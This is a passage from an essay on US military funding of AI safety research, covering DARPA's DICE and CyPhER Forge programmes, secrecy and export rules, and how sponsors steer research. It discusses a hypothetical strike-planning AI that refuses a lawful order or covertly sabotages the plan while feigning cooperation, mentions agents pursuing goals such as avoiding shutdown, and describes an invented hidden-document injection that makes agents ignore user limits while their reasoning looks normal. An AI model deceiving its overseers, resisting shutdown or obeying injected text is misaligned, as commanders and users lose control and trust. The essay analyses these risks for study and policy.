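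Later work gives more reason to doubt that explanations protect people in ordinary use. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports an online study of AI advice in which many participants spent little time on the explanations. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) argues that most explanations, correct or not, make users more satisfied. If so, satisfaction is a poor measure of safety, and DARPA was right to plan to test understanding and performance as well.

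Several problems remained unsolved when the programme ended. A vision system's input consists of pixels, but a useful explanation of why it missed a pedestrian might be about dark clothing. Even after researchers translate between the two, many changes could have altered the decision, and the software has to choose which to mention. Druce and colleagues give the example of flowers that died because nobody watered them. Both the gardener and the Queen of England could have watered them, but only the gardener's failure is a sensible explanation. The team knew of no general way to automate that judgement.

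Both teams acknowledge DARPA's funding in their papers, but the acknowledgements don't show whether the researchers would have chosen the topic anyway or how much DARPA influenced the work. The papers do show that DARPA's money didn't stop researchers from publishing embarrassing results about their own systems, at least in a programme whose problems were unclassified and mostly took the form of games.

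### Interpretability in 2026

Much interpretability research now studies the internal workings of large language models. In the DICE solicitation, Jha cites "breakthroughs in mechanistic interpretability", the attempt to work out which internal parts of a model produce which behaviour. He also cites activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal signals while it runs.

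One suggested method goes as follows. Researchers give a model the same question and answer twice, once after assigning it a role (say, supply planner) and once without. They record the model's internal activations, which are long lists of numbers, and subtract one from the other:

r = a(with role) − a(without role)

The result, r, is a "role vector". While the agent works, a controller can add a weighted copy of it to the current activations a:

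a′ = a + wr

A larger weight w pushes the agent harder towards its role. Researchers can also measure how closely the activations match r and treat a weak match as a sign that the agent is drifting.

The purpose has changed since the explainable AI programme, in which Charles River's explanations helped a person decide whether to use an agent. A steering controller can correct an agent without anyone understanding what went wrong, which suits missions that run largely unsupervised. But if the role vector misses something important about the role, the controller will enforce the mistake, and there may be nobody watching to notice.

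A controller can't steer proprietary models in this way, so for those Jha suggests using the reasoning that an agent writes out as it works, but warns that applicants must address whether that reasoning can be trusted. The DICE teams have not yet shown that either approach works on thousands of agents under attack.

### Robustness, assurance and faster flight tests

DARPA has also funded much work on making AI systems dependable. GARD worked on defences against inputs designed to deceive a model, and Assured Autonomy worked on ways to keep checking that machines with learned components are safe. Among the newer programmes, AIQ seeks mathematical guarantees about what AI systems can do, SABER attacks battlefield AI systems to find their weaknesses, and CLARA combines machine learning with logical reasoning that people can check.

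Another new programme shows how a safety method can serve a military aim that has little to do with caution. DARPA's *Cyber Physical Systems Executing in Real Time (CyPhER) Forge* (2026) solicits proposals for AI that plans and carries out test flights of experimental aircraft. DARPA complains that major weapons programmes take an average of 12 years to deliver anything, and that flight tests can take up more than half of an aircraft's development time. It wants to cut the number of test points (the separate flight conditions a crew must try) tenfold.

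The system has two parts. A "digital twin" is a fast computer model of the aircraft that predicts how it will behave and how uncertain each prediction is. An AI test agent uses these predictions to pick the manoeuvre engineers will learn the most from, while keeping the estimated danger below a limit they set. The aircraft flies the manoeuvre, the twin learns from the data, and the agent chooses again. People approve the plan before the flight and supervise during it.

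Much of this is safety research in the broad sense. The agent has to recognise dangerous manoeuvres, and by the last phase DARPA requires it to miss fewer than 1 per cent of them. A system could achieve that by declaring everything dangerous, so DARPA also requires a false-alarm rate below 10 per cent. The system must also need human intervention in fewer than one manoeuvre in ten. Challenges that measure these abilities will be the main test of whether the system is ready to control a real aircraft.

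The terms are much more restrictive than DICE's. Participants must be US citizens or permanent residents representing US companies, and anyone who needs the government's computers must pass a background check. Much of the data falls under export controls or is controlled unclassified information, which the government restricts but does not classify. DARPA must review even unclassified material before a team can release it. Researchers outside the programme may therefore learn that the safety methods worked without being able to check how. DARPA expected work to begin in the last quarter of 2026, so there are no results yet.

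### What mission alignment means

DICE contains DARPA's most explicit recent account of what it means by alignment. Jha describes behaviour that is predictable, consistent with doctrine, "mission-aligned in adherence with user intent", and resistant to failures and attacks. Agents must keep to their assigned roles, constraints, responsibilities and mission objectives, but still be able to think of new courses of action.

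On this basis, an AI system is mission-aligned to the extent that, throughout a mission, it stays within the role, limits and doctrine its military user has set and advances the objectives the user intended. DARPA leaves the mathematics to applicants, so two teams could satisfy the solicitation while measuring different things.

Mission alignment differs from obedience to an operator. Suppose a compromised agent relays a false order to abandon a supply route. An obedient agent would comply, but a mission-aligned one should recognise that the order doesn't fit the mission and keep the route open. The same could apply to a real order from a junior officer that contradicts the commander's plan.

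Alignment in this sense also differs from compliance with the law. A commander can include legal limits among the constraints, and military doctrine normally requires lawful conduct. But an agent can be perfectly aligned with an illegal mission and help commit a crime.

Alignment with the interests of everyone affected is broader still. It would include the interests of civilians near the fighting, people in neutral countries, and enemy soldiers, though not necessarily with equal weight. Mission alignment covers those interests only as far as the user's orders, doctrine or intentions do.

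Suppose an AI system helps plan air strikes. A commander orders it to plan an attack on a power station that supplies enemy radar, and military lawyers have correctly concluded that the attack is lawful. The system refuses because it predicts that the strike will cut power to a hospital and kill many patients.

| Standard | What the system must do | Does the refusal meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience to an operator | Carry out the order | No |
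| Mission alignment | Keep to its role and limits and serve the commander's intent | It depends on what the commander knew and wanted |
| Compliance with law | Break no law | Usually yes, because the law of war permits some attacks without requiring them |
| Alignment with everyone affected | Give proper weight to all the people its actions may harm or protect | It depends on whether the prediction and the moral judgement are right |

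Whether the refusal counts as mission alignment depends on what the commander knew and ordered. If the commander had ordered the staff to protect hospitals and didn't know about this one, the refusal probably serves the mission. If the commander knew about the hospital, weighed the likely deaths and went ahead, the system has replaced the commander's judgement with its own. In military terms that is a failure, even if most outsiders would be glad of the refusal.

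A correct refusal is good for the patients, but the hospital may have generators that the system doesn't know about, or the radar may be guiding missiles towards a town. An enemy could also plant false reports of hospitals to make the system refuse useful missions. DICE includes attacks through manipulated information, and an agent that stops whenever someone might suffer would be easy to manipulate this way.

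Whether the refusal is safe depends largely on how the system refuses. If it stops, reports the hospital, explains its prediction and leaves the decision to the commander, people still control what happens, because they can check the facts and cancel the attack or make the plan themselves. If it pretends to cooperate and produces a plan that it expects to fail, they have lost control without knowing it. That is unsafe even when the system's moral judgement is better than the commander's, because it could deceive people just as easily when its judgement was worse.

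An open refusal is therefore compatible with safety, and a good design should probably allow it. A strong counterargument is that a military force can't plan around equipment that may decline lawful orders. That justifies specifying in advance when a system may refuse and testing it in those cases, but not removing refusals altogether, since a system that carries out any lawful order adds no protection when the law is too permissive or the lawyers have the facts wrong.

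The technical tools could easily settle this question by accident. A drift detector trained on examples of a cooperative strike planner might classify the refusal as a fault, and a controller might then push the agent back into its role. Whoever writes the role would have to include reporting unexpected harm and refusing in certain cases. Otherwise, the controller could suppress the behaviour that would save the patients. The commander would also have to judge the system's reasons, and the Charles River participants who rejected correct explanations show that this can be difficult.

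### Shared problems and problems without a sponsor

Military and civilian users share many safety problems. Both need systems that work in unfamiliar conditions, because an agent that has memorised its training environment can be dangerous in a warehouse as well as in a battle. Both need protection against people who tamper with inputs. Neither wants an agent to go rogue by adopting "instrumental goals", which are goals pursued as a means to something else, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. A method that reliably detected such goals would also be useful to a hospital or a bank.

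A military sponsor has good reason to fund this work, because its own missions and troops suffer when the systems fail. It has less reason to fund measures that burden its own side and benefit others. These seem to include limits on what the user may do, slower deployment and protection for outsiders, though there are counterexamples to each, some quite strong.

Armed forces want limits on subordinate users. A general may want software that stops a junior officer from exceeding orders, and DICE's emphasis on doctrine would support that. The explainable AI programme also taught people when not to use an AI agent. It is much harder to find a military reason to fund limits that the highest commanders can't remove. In CyPhER Forge, for example, the user sets the level of risk that the test agent must respect.

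Military sponsors also accept delay when rushing would endanger their own people or equipment. In CyPhER Forge, an AI agent must pass a long series of simulated challenges before it can control an aircraft, and officials could conclude from the programme's statistics that a weapon needs more testing. DARPA nevertheless advertises the programme as a way to field weapons sooner. Druce and colleagues suggest that a simpler, less capable AI may make a better teammate than a more powerful one that people can't predict. A sponsor could accept that advice because it expects better performance. Research whose only benefit was to slow an arms race would be harder to justify to an agency that wants to stay ahead of its rivals.

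The military also supports some work that protects outsiders. Armed forces have legal duties towards civilians, and can lose allies and local support by killing them. The Air Force has requested mathematical ways to build ethical principles into AI, and DARPA has a programme on machine ethics called ASIMOV. The CyPhER Forge agent must adjust its plans to other air traffic, which protects strangers as well as the aircraft under test. But those flights will take place at Edwards Air Force Base in California, where a collision would bring an investigation and probably stop the tests. People who live near a foreign battlefield have far less power to make a sponsor pay attention, so their protection depends much more on whether the mission explicitly requires it.

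## Secrecy rules and what they do to safety research

Outsiders need to be able to read the military's safety research to judge whether it protects them. Several sets of rules affect whether they can. These rules come from different officials and restrict different things, though people often call them all "secrecy".

### Four kinds of restriction

| Restriction | Who imposes it, and when | What a researcher may then not do |
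|---|---|---|
| Classification | An authorised government official, on judging that release would damage national security | Share the information with anyone who lacks a security clearance and a need to know it |
| Controlled unclassified information (CUI) | A government agency, when a law, regulation or government-wide policy calls for protecting that type of information | Share it with people who have no lawful government purpose for it, or keep it on a computer that doesn't meet the security standard |
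| Export control | The Commerce or State Department, through lists of controlled technology | Send listed technology abroad, or show it to a foreign national in the US, without any licence the rules require |
| Publication review | The sponsor, through a clause in the funding agreement | Release results before the sponsor has seen or approved them |

Classification is the strictest of the secrecy rules. The executive order that governs it forbids officials to classify information to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment. It also bars them from classifying basic scientific research that has no clear connection to national security. Outsiders cannot easily check whether officials follow these limits.

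People don't need a security clearance to handle Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI). The category is very broad, so a military programme may have its own guide to what counts as CUI, as DICE does.

Export controls apply no matter who pays for the research. The Commerce Department handles technology with both civilian and military uses, and the State Department handles technology meant for weapons. If a professor shows controlled technical data to a foreign student in an American laboratory, this legally counts as an export to the student's country. Both departments exempt published information and the results of fundamental research, and much AI software needs no licence anyway.

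A sponsor can review publications only if the university or company has agreed to it. In the mild form of review, the sponsor reads a draft and comments. A Louisiana Tech checklist for reading research contracts (2019) cites an Army clause that requires researchers to "confer and consult" before they release results. In the strict form, researchers can't release anything without written permission.

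Several restrictions can apply to one paper, as they can in CyPhER Forge, DARPA's flight-testing programme.

### The 1985 directive

American policy on open research still rests on NSDD-189, a one-page directive that President Ronald Reagan signed in September 1985. Officials feared that the Soviet bloc was collecting military technology from American universities. A National Academy of Sciences study, sponsored by the Pentagon and the National Science Foundation, had found that a significant amount of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open publication were only a minor source.

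The White House directive *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) says that the results of fundamental research are to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the funding agency must classify them. Agencies are supposed to decide whether to classify results before making an award, and to review their awards periodically afterwards.

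Under the directive, an agency that worries about a university's fundamental research can classify the results or leave them unrestricted, but it may not quietly ask the researchers to hold back an unclassified paper.

The directive makes one exception, for restrictions that "applicable U.S. Statutes" provide. Congress could therefore restrict unclassified research by passing a law, and export control already rests on statutes. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* warned soon after the directive appeared that it and its cover memorandum contained a loophole. The Physics Today editorial *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* welcomed the directive as a milestone after nearly a decade of argument over controls, but added that its value would depend on how officials applied it.

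The directive is still in use. DARPA quotes the directive's definition of fundamental research in the DICE solicitation, and the Pentagon's standard contract clause on disclosure cites it by name.

### How a project gains or loses fundamental status

That clause is 252.204-7000 in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's contracting rulebook. Contracting officers insert it when a contractor will see or produce unclassified information that may be too sensitive to release, according to the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026).

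Under the clause, DFARS's *Disclosure of Information* (2016), a performer may not give anyone outside its own organisation any unclassified information "pertaining to any part of this contract" or a related programme. There are three exceptions:

- the contracting officer has approved the release in writing;
- the information is already public;
- the information comes from a project that the contracting officer has determined in writing to be fundamental research.

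The clause covers much more than journal papers, including conference talks and emails to colleagues at other universities. The performer must submit a request at least ten business days before the planned release, stating what it wants to release, in what medium and why. A subcontractor has to send its request through the main contractor. The clause sets no deadline for the officer's answer, so it may take longer than ten business days. Until 2013 the notice period was 45 days.

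To use the third exception, the agency, the contractor and whoever will do the research must first agree on the scope of the project. The project must not involve any "covered defense information", a category that includes CUI connected with the contract. The contracting officer then records the decision in writing. Universities asked for this to happen at the proposal stage, and the Department of Defense (2013) agreed that it should. A professor who waits until a paper is ready may find that nobody made the decision.

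A project can also lose its status as fundamental research through routine-looking terms. The warning signs on Louisiana Tech's checklist include a ban on access by people who are not US citizens and a right for the sponsor to claim the results as trade secrets. The university tells its staff to try to negotiate different language, for instance by showing that the university's part of a larger project is fundamental research.

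Publication restrictions can also limit who may work on a project. Suppose a university lets a sponsor veto papers about a new tool for monitoring AI agents. With that restriction in place, the researchers can no longer rely on the export exemption for fundamental research. If the tool contains controlled technology, the university may then need a licence before a foreign doctoral student can work on it. The student might have to leave the project, even though the veto clause doesn't mention foreign students. Some universities refuse restricted work altogether, partly to avoid this.

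### What DICE's researchers may publish

DICE combines open and restricted work in one programme. DARPA expects the adaptor teams to work entirely with unclassified information, while the testing team will also handle controlled unclassified information (CUI). Jha requires testing proposals to demonstrate the ability to protect CUI, and reviewers will reject any that don't before considering their technical merit.

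The testing platform will be public, but some of the third-phase scenarios will be CUI, and DARPA will not release those.

DARPA hasn't explained how adaptor teams that work only with unclassified information will learn from tests on restricted scenarios, and it asks applicants for the testing role to propose a way. A team might learn only that its agents abandoned their roles in a scenario it can't see. It would know that its controller has a weakness, but would have to guess the cause from whatever the testing team was allowed to share. The public couldn't reproduce the failure.

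Some DARPA awards require researchers to get permission before publishing. DARPA says this is because some of the research is likely to reveal how military systems perform, or manufacturing methods that are unique and critical to defence. Whether a team needs permission depends partly on whether it is at a university or a company, so two adaptor teams with similar results could have different rights to publish them.

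Handling CUI also takes money and equipment. The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) sets computer security levels for its suppliers. DICE requires adaptor teams to meet Level 1, which is basic protection for contract information, and testing teams to meet Level 2, which is meant for CUI. Subcontractors that handle the same information must also comply. A university computing cluster on which hundreds of students run AI models is unlikely to meet Level 2. The researchers would probably need a separate system, so they could not easily use the cluster's spare capacity for large experiments.

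The Pentagon eased the rules in July 2026 by suspending the second phase of CMMC, which was due to start in November. Officials may still require organisations to assess themselves at Level 1 or Level 2, and anyone who handles covered defence information must still meet the underlying security standard. The Department of War has also announced a review of ways to lower barriers for small businesses and newcomers. These changes may reduce paperwork for a small safety laboratory, but they do not give it any new right to publish.

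### Screening the researchers

The Pentagon also screens the people who do open research. Applicants to DARPA's DICE program who want a cooperative agreement or an "other transaction" agreement must submit a biographical form and a list of other funding for each key researcher. DARPA uses these documents to look for foreign influence.

The Department of War (2026) publishes a table, known as a decision matrix, for these reviews. It covers foreign talent recruitment programmes, funding, patents, and ties to organisations on US government blacklists. Taking part in a "malign" recruitment programme disqualifies a researcher, and so does planning to do the project with a blacklisted organisation. Other ties from the past five years require "mitigation", which officials decide case by case. Joint papers alone are not a reason to refuse funding.

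Suppose an American interpretability researcher wrote a paper in 2024 with an engineer at Alibaba, which the Pentagon now lists as a Chinese military company. A July 2026 court order temporarily lifted some of the procurement consequences, but contracting officers must otherwise treat the company as listed. Reviewers use the blacklists as they stand on the day of the review, so the paper would probably require mitigation even if there was no reason for concern in 2024. The researcher could still get the grant, but could not propose to continue the work with Alibaba.

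These rules became stricter after an investigation by Congress. *New Pentagon Research Security Initiatives Announced Following Select Committee Investigations*, from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, describes about 1,400 papers published between June 2023 and June 2025 that involved collaboration with Chinese organisations. Just over half involved partners connected with China's defence research and industry. The figures don't show how much of this collaboration gave China anything useful that it couldn't have read in the published papers.

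In January 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, announced a new order that bars listed Chinese military companies from receiving fundamental research grants, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*. The order also creates a shared database of risk reviews, adds annual spot checks of awards, and calls for automated vetting and continuous monitoring "where practicable".

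The Pentagon has a practical reason to automate vetting. Sternstein (2026) reports in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* that an inspector general had found only two people overseeing the vetting of 27,000 research awards. David Cattler, who until September 2025 led the agency that vets people for security clearances, told her that AI tools are very useful for finding patterns in large amounts of data, but he thinks human analysts have to judge context and intent.

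For illustration, suppose each of the 27,000 awards has one lead researcher, and 27 of these people are hiding a serious foreign tie. Suppose also that the software catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. It would flag about 24 people correctly and about 1,350 wrongly, so fewer than one in 50 of those flagged would be hiding such a tie. Two overseers could not examine all those cases carefully, and might start trusting the software.

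A mistaken accusation of spying can harm safety research as well as the person accused. Chinese and American researchers both study how to keep AI systems under control, and they have good reasons to compare results. Sternstein's sources worry about software that cannot tell a spy from a Chinese professor who publishes AI safety studies. Some academics also fear a repeat of the China Initiative, in which the Justice Department charged dozens of scientists of Chinese descent and later dropped nearly all the charges. A cautious American researcher might decline to write another paper with Chinese colleagues. Nobody has yet measured how often this happens.

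The Department of War later announced in a press release that 30 American institutions had to audit their foreign collaborations by 31 August 2026 and end "problematic partnerships" to remain eligible for funding. ClearanceJobs reported that Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, objected to the implication that universities are bad partners on security.

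### One flaw in three projects

An invented example shows how secrecy rules affect a single discovery. A university team is testing a language model that anyone can download and thousands of companies use. The team finds that a short passage hidden in a document makes agents built on the model ignore the limits their users set. The agents' written reasoning still looks normal, so a person checking it would notice nothing.

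If a team with an open grant finds a flaw in a model, everyone in the laboratory, including the foreign students, learns of it on the first day. Within a week the team tells the developer and asks another university to repeat the test. It doesn't need the sponsor's permission to do this, so it can tell the sponsor immediately or wait for the next progress report. The team gives the developer about 90 days to fix the flaw before publishing, as security researchers often do. After that anyone can read the paper, including people who want to exploit the flaw, and users who downloaded the model earlier may still be running the faulty version.

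**In a CUI project,** the team finds the same flaw while testing a supply planner on a restricted military scenario. At first, only people authorised to use the scenario learn of it. The team tells the programme manager within days, but the developer is outside the organisation, so the disclosure clause requires written permission even for a warning. With ten business days' notice required, the developer would normally learn of the flaw after two weeks at the earliest.

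A sensible official would separate the flaw from the scenario, immediately approve a warning to the developer, and later approve a paper that omits the military details. If the official refuses or doesn't answer, companies keep using a model the team knows is unsafe. If an outside researcher finds and publishes the same flaw, the team may discuss what that researcher made public, but it still can't reveal the rest of its own evidence.

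Researchers on a classified project might find a flaw in an AI model used in a system that helps choose military targets. At first, only colleagues with clearances and a need to know learn of the flaw, followed by the sponsor. The model's developer hears of it only if it has suitably cleared staff or if officials produce a version of the finding that they can release. Officials may not want to produce one, because a rival military might be using the same model.

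The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a company about a software flaw or keep it secret for intelligence and military use. It is unclear whether this process would cover a flaw in an AI model's behaviour rather than its code. No outsider could set a deadline for disclosing such a flaw to the companies that rely on the model.

| Who learns of the flaw | Open grant | CUI project | Classified project |
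|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | When the team tells it, or in the next report | Within days | Within days |
| Developer | Within a week | After written approval, so usually two weeks or more | Only if officials allow it |
| Other researchers | One group within a week, the rest after about 90 days | If officials approve a paper | Possibly never |

### The case against secrecy

Secrecy prevents replication, a serious problem in AI safety because results are often fragile. A tool that detects deception in one model may fail on the next version. When the code and tests are public, a student can discover this in an afternoon. Even publishing just a metric helps. Outsiders can spot the weakness in DICE's measure of incoherence only because DARPA published the formula.

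People may repeat a failure they haven't heard about. Because the Charles River team published its embarrassing result about the Amidar agent, a company that trains drones in a similar way can check for the same weakness. If the result had been controlled unclassified information (CUI), each contractor might have had to discover the weakness separately, perhaps after an accident.

Secrecy also leaves the sponsor largely in charge of judging its own programme. The officials who decide whether to release a bad result may have promised their superiors a good one. Even an honest official who believes that a flaw is minor will see little reason to let outsiders examine it.

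### The case for secrecy

Some details of safety research are dangerous to publish, because an attack may work on the day it appears, while organisations can take months to replace a faulty model. The danger is greater for a weapon, because an enemy who knows which false signal confuses its targeting software could direct the weapon at civilians or at the force that launched it.

Restricted research can also use real information about threats. An enemy's agent could behave differently from the simulated traitors in DICE, and intelligence agencies may know how a particular enemy forges messages or jams radio links. Researchers with access to that knowledge could test the attacks that matter most, which they could hardly do if they had to publish everything.

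*When Failures Travel*, a preliminary analysis of open AI research, argues that publishing failed models and known limitations may save a military laboratory from repeating the same mistakes, and so make it easier to adapt civilian AI for war. A researcher who opposes military AI might therefore have reasons to withhold negative results too. But the same disclosure would help a hospital avoid an unreliable model, and the researcher can't choose who reads it.

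Giordano and DiEuliis (2026), in *Fortifying Technologic Innovation in National Defense*, defend the January order by arguing that security and innovation are equally fundamental to national defence. They are concerned about foreign interference and theft. Those risks are a reason to protect a project's unpublished data and check for hidden obligations, but they do little to justify withholding a finished safety result that companies need.

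### The cryptography dispute

Something similar happened in cryptography, the science of codes, during the 1970s and early 1980s. For decades the US National Security Agency (NSA) had done most of the advanced American work in secret. Then university researchers invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key.

The NSA worried that other countries would adopt codes it couldn't break. In 1977 one of its employees, writing as a private individual, warned the organisers of a conference that papers on cryptography might violate export law. Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor, presented his students' work himself because the university's lawyers thought he would be easier to defend than they would. In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two inventions, one by a professor in Wisconsin and the other by a group in Seattle.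 It withdrew both orders after protests.

The dispute extended to funding in 1980, when Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of the RSA code, learned that the NSA wanted to pay for some of the work he had asked the National Science Foundation to fund. He said he wouldn't take the NSA's money because he feared the agency would restrict what he could publish. A group convened by the American Council on Education then recommended a compromise in which researchers would voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. George Davida, the Wisconsin professor who had received a secrecy order, was a member of the group and dissented.

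The history of the Data Encryption Standard is good evidence for both sides. IBM designed it in the 1970s with advice from the NSA, and the government adopted it for civilian use. The designers kept some of their reasons for the design secret, and critics suspected that the NSA had planted a hidden weakness.

They seem to have been wrong about that. In 1990, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful attack called differential cryptanalysis, and the standard resisted it surprisingly well. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained in 1994 that his team had known about the attack since 1974. They had strengthened the code against it and then, after discussions with the NSA, kept it secret because it would also work against many other codes.

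Secrecy kept a dangerous attack technique out of the open literature for about 16 years, and the secret knowledge made a public product safer. But designers elsewhere didn't know about the attack, and in 1987 a team in Japan published a code, FEAL, that proved very vulnerable to it. Critics of secrecy fear this kind of repeated failure.

Critics were right about another weakness, the short key. The NSA had persuaded IBM that 56 bits were enough. In 1977 Hellman and Whitfield Diffie estimated that a machine costing $20 million could find any key in about a day by trying them all. Computers became cheaper, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, built such a machine for less than $250,000. Outsiders could make this criticism because the algorithm was public, even though the reasons for its design were secret.

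Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say how much information the NSA would have lost if researchers had published differential cryptanalysis in 1974. Public-key cryptography is a stronger case against relying on secrecy. British government mathematicians had discovered its main ideas by 1974 and kept them secret until 1997, but American academics found the same ideas independently within a few years. When outsiders can easily rediscover something, secrecy mostly delays the people who would have used it for protection. Keeping the flaw in the invented example secret would probably have the same effect, since thousands of people can download and test the model.

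### Classified tests of AI models

Testing AI models for nuclear weapons risks is harder, because the information needed to recognise a dangerous answer may be secret. A public test of whether a model could help someone build a nuclear bomb would need a marking scheme, and an accurate one would help bomb-makers.

Since 2024, the AI company Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. NNSA experts tested Anthropic's Claude models in a secure setting, then gave the company a list of warning signs written for staff without access to nuclear secrets. Anthropic built a filter that checks conversations for these signs. In August 2025, the company reported that in a preliminary test on artificial prompts, the filter caught about 95 per cent of the worrying ones and wrongly flagged none of the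 harmless ones. In real conversations, however, it flagged some harmless discussion of current events.

This supports the argument for using real threat data. University researchers could not have produced the same warning signs with as much authority, and the experts made the filter possible without publishing any weapon secrets. The arrangement also avoided the worst outcome of the hypothetical classified project, because the developer received something it could act on.

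Outsiders still have to take most of it on trust because Anthropic doesn't publish the results of the nuclear tests. They can't tell how close a model came to giving useful help, or whether the testers asked the right questions. Both organisations may have judged the risks well, but their public statement would look much the same if they had missed something important. The preliminary test measures how well the filter recognises certain prompts, not how much the model knows.

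The organisations could reduce this problem without revealing anything that would help a bomb-maker. They could publish which versions of a model the experts tested, for how long, and whether the company changed anything as a result. They could also let a few outside specialists with security clearance examine the full results and say publicly whether they agree with the conclusions.

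## How sponsors steer research without giving orders

Officials write down secrecy rules and contract clauses, so anyone can look up how these restrict a project. A sponsor can also change what people study without any rule, because a professor who reads this year's calls for proposals may start thinking about a different problem.

### What counts as steering

A sponsor steers research without giving orders when its money, or the hope of getting it, changes what researchers study or how they study it.

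Suppose a defence agency begins to fund a professor who has spent years working out how to tell when an AI model is hiding its aims. If the agency specifies a detector for drone software and she agrees to build it, both sides know that the agency has commissioned the work. If the agency stops her from publishing her findings, that is censorship, and it limits what other people can learn. The agency may also have picked her because she already wanted to study this problem, in which case her work continues as before, with more students.

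Steering is harder to see than a direct order. A professor might notice that recent military funding calls keep mentioning teams of AI agents, and move her research from single models to teams before she applies for anything. Her interest could be sincere, and she could truthfully tell a colleague that nobody had told her what to do.

A sponsor can also change what a whole field studies without changing anyone's mind. If it spends ten years funding people who already prefer one kind of question, those people train most of the next generation, and fewer people are left to teach the others. A study of the field would then find a lot of steering, even if a study of individual careers found none.

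To prove that a sponsor steered research, one would have to show that people studied different things than they would have if someone else had paid. The comparison has to be with another sponsor rather than with complete freedom, because almost all AI researchers have a sponsor of some sort.

One method is to compare researchers who won an award with those who narrowly missed it. Suppose that 20 per cent of the winners' papers were about drifting agents before the award, and 60 per cent afterwards. Among the near misses, who found money elsewhere, the share rose from 20 to 45 per cent. Then:

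steering effect = (60 − 20) − (45 − 20) = 15 percentage points

Most of the winners' apparent change would have happened anyway, because the whole field was moving in the same direction. But the true effect could be larger than 15 points, since the losers also read the call and may have changed direction to suit it. Historians rarely have figures like these and must rely on rougher comparisons.

### What the Pentagon's calls ask for

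Widder, Gururaja and Suchman looked for signs of influence in the calls for proposals. They began with 46,175 documents from grants.gov, the US government's public database of funding opportunities, and kept the 9,292 that came from the Pentagon. Removing files that weren't PDFs left 7,187 documents from late 2007 to late 2023.

They used software to search this collection, group calls that recurred from year to year, and sort passages into 40 topics. The findings come from close reading of far fewer documents, mainly DARPA calls about AI on the battlefield and documents from three recurring programmes of basic research. These programmes are MURI, the university scheme that funded SOLIR; the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, for individual professors; and Minerva, for social scientists.

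Military purposes appear throughout the calls for basic research. The 2024 fellowship call offers support for "blue sky" ideas, but its stated objectives include creating new capabilities for the Pentagon and training students for the defence workforce. In a call for research on lidar, which measures distances with laser light, the Army Research Office suggested that the results could help aim artillery.

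Widder and colleagues also found a recurring argument they call the "one small problem" caveat. Officials praise a method, point out that it doesn't yet work under realistic conditions, and ask for research to close the gap. In a 2021 MURI topic, for instance, officials credit reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error) with dramatic success at games such as chess and Go, then doubt whether it will work on practical problems. This argument lets officials defend past spending while asking for more. It also steers the research towards military uses, because the realistic conditions are usually military ones.

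Civilian funders also use this argument, so finding it in military calls doesn't show that the military has changed anything. Widder and colleagues could have made a comparison, because the 36,883 documents they set aside at the first step came from other federal agencies. Counting how often the argument appears in calls from the National Science Foundation, for example, would help show whether it is specific to the military. They didn't count it even in the Pentagon's calls, and they describe their analysis as indicative rather than comprehensive.

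Widder and colleagues call the relationship between researchers and the sponsor "mutual enlistment", which seems fair, because some of their evidence suggests that researchers also influence the sponsor. Techniques tend to appear in funding calls shortly after they become fashionable in universities. In 2017 and 2018, officials complained of the "crippling fragility" of deep learning (training large neural networks on a lot of data), and several calls forbade applicants to use it. Researchers elsewhere kept using it, and within a few years Pentagon officials were writing as though military AI based on deep learning was inevitable.

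The fellowship's neuroscience topic is a more plausible example of steering. In 2016 it covered soldiers who were short of sleep or overloaded with data, and devices to help people recover from brain injuries. In later years most of the topic concerned what the brain could teach AI developers, and the devices were meant to connect soldiers with AI systems. If neuroscientists changed their projects to win the fellowship, the sponsor steered them, but the calls don't show whether any did. Widder and colleagues acknowledge that studying the grants themselves would deepen their work.

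### Basic research as a moral shelter

Widder and colleagues also argue that the label "basic" gives researchers "moral wiggle room" because it lets them regard weapons as someone else's responsibility. In one of their examples, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon who were debating the ethics of military funding separated weapons research from other research. They counted Crusher, an autonomous tactical vehicle, as other research because the university hadn't built any weapons onto it.

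In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) call AI researchers "implicated", a term for people who contribute to a harm or benefit from it without directing it. They argue that even basic research brings universities and the military closer together and makes it easier for knowledge and people to move between them. They say they don't mean this as an accusation of guilt.

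The distinction between basic and applied research is real. Anyone can read a published theorem, and it may be more useful to a hospital than to an army. A mathematician who studies rule-based reasoning also contributes much less directly to a missile than the engineer who writes its guidance software, and most people give that difference some moral weight.

Researchers are less removed from the military uses of their work when the call for proposals describes those uses. MURI applicants had to explain in their white papers how the research might improve the Pentagon's capabilities. A researcher who has written that explanation can't credibly claim never to have thought about military uses. They may still have a good defence of the work, but it has to justify helping the military in this way, and calling the research "basic" doesn't do that.

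It is unknown how many researchers use the word to avoid facing the purpose of the funding, and calls for proposals are poor evidence of what applicants believe. Some researchers take the money knowing what it is for, and a few refuse it.

### The Mansfield Amendment

Mike Mansfield, the majority leader in the US Senate, thought American science depended too much on the Pentagon and wanted civilian agencies to pay for more of it. In November 1969, during the protests against the Vietnam War, Congress passed his amendment to the Pentagon's annual authorisation act. The amendment barred the department from funding any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". In the early 1970s, some AI researchers didn't see the military case for their own projects.

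The strict wording lasted only a year. The next act required just a "potential relationship" to a military function, as judged by the Secretary of Defense. But by then officials knew that Congress might ask what a project was for, so they had a reason to ask researchers the same question.

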